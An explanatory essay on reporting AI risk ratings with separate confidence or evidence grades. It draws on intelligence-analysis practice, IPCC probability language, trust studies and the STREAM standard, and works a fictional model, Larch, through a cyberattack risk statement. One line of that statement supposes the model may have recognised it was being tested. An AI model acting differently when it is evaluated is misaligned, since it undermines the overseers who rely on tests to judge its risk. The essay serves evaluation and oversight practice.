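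Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee kept the two judgements separate in August 2013, well before the current guidance. It concluded that the Syrian government was "highly likely" to be responsible for a chemical attack near Damascus. In a separate sentence, it expressed high confidence in all its assessments except the one about the government's precise motive, so ministers could see which part of the argument was weakest.

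### One rating or two?

A driver approaching an old bridge needs only a single weight limit. If the engineers are unsure how strong the bridge is, they should set the limit lower, because the driver can't inspect the bridge. The owner also needs to know why the limit is low, because rusted steel needs repair, while steel that nobody has looked at since 1970 needs an inspection.

Likewise, including uncertainty in an AI system's risk level suits people who have to apply one cautious limit and cannot investigate further, while reporting it separately suits people who can choose between gathering evidence and reducing the danger.

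Suppose a developer may release a model only if the top of its risk range is below 1%. Model A has a range of 0.01% to 3% and Model B has a range of 2.5% to 3%, so the rule blocks both. A further test of A would take two weeks and would have an 80% chance of showing that its risk is below 1%. Better safeguards would take 13 weeks for either model. Testing A first, and improving its safeguards only if necessary, would delay it by an average of 4.6 weeks instead of 13. Testing B first would waste two weeks, because its whole range is above 1%. A developer who was told only that both models were "too risky" would not know that only A was worth testing first.

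An estimate can also be raised to account for uncertainty more than once. If the testers double their estimate to be safe, and the risk team and then the board each double it again, the final figure is eight times the original, and readers can't tell from it how much was added as caution.

But the two judgements cannot be completely separate. In a critique of confidence levels written in 2019, the US National Intelligence University (NIU, 2024) gives a hypothetical example in which analysts say that a country will "almost certainly" invade its neighbour tomorrow, but that they have low confidence in this judgement. NIU calls this nonsensical. If their evidence is that poor, they have no basis for near-certainty.

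A rating of "very low risk" is also a claim of near-certainty, that a catastrophe will not happen. If there is a probability *f* that the argument for the rating is wrong, and the risk would then be *r*, the overall risk is at least

*f* × *r*.

If *r* is 2%, for example, a developer claiming a risk below 0.1% must be more than 95% sure that its argument is sound. If it is less sure, it should report a higher risk level, as Anthropic may have done in August 2026.

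The risk level should include the effect of uncertainty on the average risk, and a separate grade should show how strong the evidence is. The developer has to say that the level already includes this effect, or cautious readers will add their own margin and count the same uncertainty twice.

A reporting format that combines a level, a range and an evidence grade meets most of these needs. Readers need the grade to judge how far to trust the range, though the two can look redundant. Suppose two teams both report a low risk with a range of 0.1% to 1%. One used three different methods that agreed, while the other asked a single expert. The first team's range would probably change little after another test, but the second team's could move by a factor of ten.

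The form works less well when the range covers several levels, such as 0.01% to 3%. The developer should then publish a rule for choosing the level, such as using its best estimate. When nobody can defend any range, the developer should follow the IPCC's practice and describe the evidence without giving a level. A regulator can decide in advance how to treat an unrated model.

In January 1976, the US Defense Intelligence Agency put percentages into two of its major product lines to show how likely each judgement was to be valid, according to *ICs Struggle to Express*. It also used letters to show analysts' confidence in their sources, as NIU notes. The agency later dropped the experiment, but some of its assessments afterwards still gave numerical odds and mentioned that the strength of the evidence had been a factor.

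### How readers take such statements

People disagree widely about what probability words mean. In 1951, American analysts wrote that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility". One of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant by it. As he recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), their answers ranged from about 20% to about 80%.

Official definitions do not remove the confusion. A 40% chance is "unlikely" to an American analyst, a "realistic possibility" to a British one and "about as likely as not" to the IPCC, and most readers never look up the definitions. Budescu and colleagues (2014), in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements Around the World*, asked more than 10,000 people in 24 countries to interpret eight sentences from IPCC reports. Some saw only the words, and others also saw the numbers. People generally read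 the words as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Most took "very likely", which means at least 90%, to mean about 70%. In every country, putting the numerical range beside the words brought people's answers closer to the official meaning.

If the same tendency applies to "very low risk", readers will imagine a higher risk than the developer intended. The developer can easily fix this by printing the range next to the words.

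Developers may worry that admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments on this question, with 5,780 people in total. Participants saw facts about subjects such as unemployment and migration, with or without a statement of uncertainty. One experiment was a preregistered replication with a national sample, and another ran on the BBC News website. Stating the uncertainty reduced trust in the numbers only slightly, and mostly when it was stated in words rather than as a numerical range. Words such as "estimated" or "about" did not make people see the number as more uncertain, so "estimated low risk" would be a poor way to warn readers that the evidence is weak.

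However, *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* describes an earlier study in which people who saw a forecast of Covid-19 deaths as a range expressed less trust in scientists than those who saw a single number. An AI risk rating is more like a forecast than like an unemployment figure, so this study may be the better guide. People also react differently to ranges. In research on environmental health risks, reviewed in *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, ranges made officials seem honest and competent to between 25% and 49% of participants, and dishonest and incompetent to between 8% and 20%.

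A small loss of trust is acceptable if the evidence is weak, because people who completely trusted a rating given without caveats were trusting it too much. It is a bigger problem if a developer that admits its uncertainty loses customers to one that doesn't. A common reporting standard would reduce that disadvantage.

### What AI reporting standards require

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes such a standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, and draws on consultations with 23 experts from governments, universities, civil society and AI companies. Under the standard, developers report a measure of uncertainty, the number of test runs, what results would have changed their conclusion, and whether they had told anyone this in advance. They also disclose notable disagreements and how long staff had to consider the results before release. If a detail is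 too dangerous to publish, an independent third party can examine it and add a statement to the report.

The sample text shows what a good commitment might look like. A fictional developer lists five findings, such as a model outscoring experts on at least two benchmarks. Before testing begins, it tells the British and American testing institutes that any three of these findings will raise the risk level, so it can't easily change the rule after seeing the results.

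Another of the samples shows why a confidence interval is not enough. An invented model scores 47.3% on a test, with a 95% interval of 42.1% to 52.5%. With better scaffolding, more resources and the best of five answers, it scores 63.7%. The interval covers random variation between runs but not the effect of weak elicitation, which is often larger. McCaslin and colleagues therefore also want developers to describe their elicitation and report results under different conditions.

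STREAM measures how completely a developer reports its tests, not how good the tests are. A developer could get full marks for an honest account of a poor test, which would still help outsiders see that the test was poor. The standard also has no single grade for confidence in the overall conclusion, so readers have to judge that confidence themselves from a long list of details.

Samadi adds that a report should state whether a result describes the model alone or the model with its safeguards. If a developer publishes only the result with safeguards on, readers may credit the model with safety that comes from a filter around it.

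The International AI Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues is the closest equivalent to an IPCC report on AI. Its warning about the evaluation gap concerns weak evidence in the field as a whole, so readers still have to work out how much it should lower their confidence in one company's rating.

### Rewriting a "low risk" rating

Suppose a developer publishes this rating for an invented model called Larch: "We assess the risk of a major cyberattack as low." The developer defines "low" as a probability of 0.1% to 1% and "moderate" as 1% to 10%.

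The rating comes from multiplying two estimates. Before testing, the developer thought there was a 20% chance that Larch could carry out a major attack. Its tests found no such ability. If the tests would detect the ability 50% to 90% of the time when it is present, the chance that Larch has it is now between 2.4% and 11.1%, as in the earlier example of a clean test result. The developer thinks that if Larch has the ability, there is a 2% to 10% chance that someone will get past the safeguards and use it for a major attack within a year. The two lowest figures give a risk of about 0.05%, the two highest give 1.1%, and middle values of 7% and 5% give 0.35%.

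A full statement could read:

> Larch poses a low risk of a cyberattack causing more than $1 billion of damage in the year after release. The best estimate is 0.35%, with a plausible range of 0.05% to 1.1%. These figures already allow for doubts about the tests. The evidence is thin. With its safeguards off, Larch did not complete a full attack in any of 60 tests, but nobody has measured how often these tests detect the ability in a model that has it. Four employees estimated how well the safeguards would hold, and one of them thought the overall risk was moderate. Two outside testers had six working days with the final model. They reran 12 of the tests and got the same results, but did not use their own methods or try to break the safeguards. Nobody could determine whether Larch recognised that it was being tested. No outsider saw its chain of thought or the version that staff use. If anyone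 gets Larch to complete a full attack, the rating will rise to moderate. If an outside team shows that the tests detect the ability at least 80% of the time, the top of the range will fall to about 0.5%. The developer will publish that team's findings by 1 March. Until then, it will use the safeguards it requires for a moderate risk.

The conditions in the last paragraph follow from the same calculation. If Larch definitely has the ability, the risk is 2% to 10%, which is moderate. If the tests detect it at least 80% of the time, the chance that Larch has it is at most 4.8%, and the risk is at most about 0.5%. Readers who disagree with an input can change it and recalculate the rating.

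A table comparing several models would need only the first of these rows for Larch. The other rows show how new findings would change that entry.

| Situation | Risk level | Range | Evidence | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At release | Low | 0.05% to 1.1% | Thin | Reran 12 of 60 tests |
| Tests prove at least 80% sensitive | Low | 0.05% to 0.5% | Moderate | Measured how well the tests work |
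| Larch completes a full attack | Moderate | 2% to 10% | Moderate | Depends on who found it |

The table describes the evidence as "thin" instead of giving "low confidence", because "low risk, low confidence" uses "low" for both something good and something bad. A hurried reader could take the phrase to mean that the developer has little confidence in the model. A table of several models should also distinguish outside checks that weren't done from those that the developer didn't disclose.

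The headline is harder to get right because most people will read nothing else. METR (2025) faced this problem when it published its trial of experienced programmers, who worked more slowly with AI tools. METR considered emphasising the more robust result, that the programmers overestimated the benefit, but decided this would not do justice to the slowdown it had measured. It expected people to share the main chart on its own, so it put as much context as it could into the chart's title and subtitle, including how experienced the programmers were. METR tries to give the most accurate description it can at every length, from one sentence to a full report, because if it left out the short version, someone who knew less would probably write one.

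A headline for Larch could be "Larch's cyberattack risk looks low, but outsiders have checked little of the evidence". This leaves out the range, which few people would remember, but keeps the warning about the evidence. "Larch is low risk" would overstate what the developer knows. "Experts can't rule out Larch cyberattack" would be true of almost any capable model, so it would frighten people without telling them anything about Larch.

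### Are confidence grades just opinions?

Confidence grades are partly subjective and can be badly wrong. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies expressed high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but inspectors found no such stockpiles after the invasion. NIU notes that the assessment used confidence levels without explaining them. Agencies later disagreed about what the levels meant, and analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default, although a grade given to almost every assessment doesn't help readers compare them.

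Clear criteria help officials report how confident they are in a rating. New Zealand Civil Defence's *Confidence Table*, which officials use alongside assessments of natural hazards, describes five confidence levels in concrete terms. At the lowest level for supporting evidence, there are no historical events and no scientific model. At the highest, a recent event of similar size has happened in the same community and the model is of the highest quality. Two officials can check whether such an event has happened. AI evaluators could not copy these criteria exactly, because an unprecedented catastrophe would always be rated at the lowest level, but they could ask whether anyone has measured a test's sensitivity or whether an independent team has used different methods.

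Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. They suggest that each expert write down a judgement before the group discusses the evidence. If three reviewers separately grade Larch's evidence as thin, thin and moderate, publishing all three grades shows how subjective the choice was.

Over time, outsiders could test the grades by tracking how often developers revise their ratings, since catastrophes are too rare to use. Suppose that within a year developers revise 2 of 20 ratings with strong evidence and 9 of 20 with thin evidence. A difference that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time, so the grades would help readers judge which ratings are likely to change. If developers revised both groups equally often, they should replace the grades.

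A risk rating without a confidence grade is also subjective, because someone at the company had to decide that the tests were good enough to support a "low" rating. A confidence grade makes that decision visible.

A more serious worry is that people will use low confidence as an excuse to do nothing. A developer could call the evidence of danger too weak to justify a delay, and a regulator could put off acting every year by asking for one more study. As McCaslin and colleagues point out, the tobacco industry used flawed research for decades to promote smoking as safe.

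But doctors regularly act on weak evidence. According to the summary points in HIFA's *BMJ*, low certainty under GRADE usually leads to a conditional recommendation, so a patient with pneumonia still gets advice about treatment. ODNI likewise tells analysts not to reduce their risk of being wrong by avoiding difficult judgements.

A confidence grade is much harder to use as an excuse if the developer commits in advance to a deadline and to what it will do if it misses the deadline. Larch's developer must keep the stronger safeguards until it publishes the outside team's findings, so every week of delay costs it money. Without that commitment, it could rate the evidence as thin, promise a review and benefit from never finishing it.
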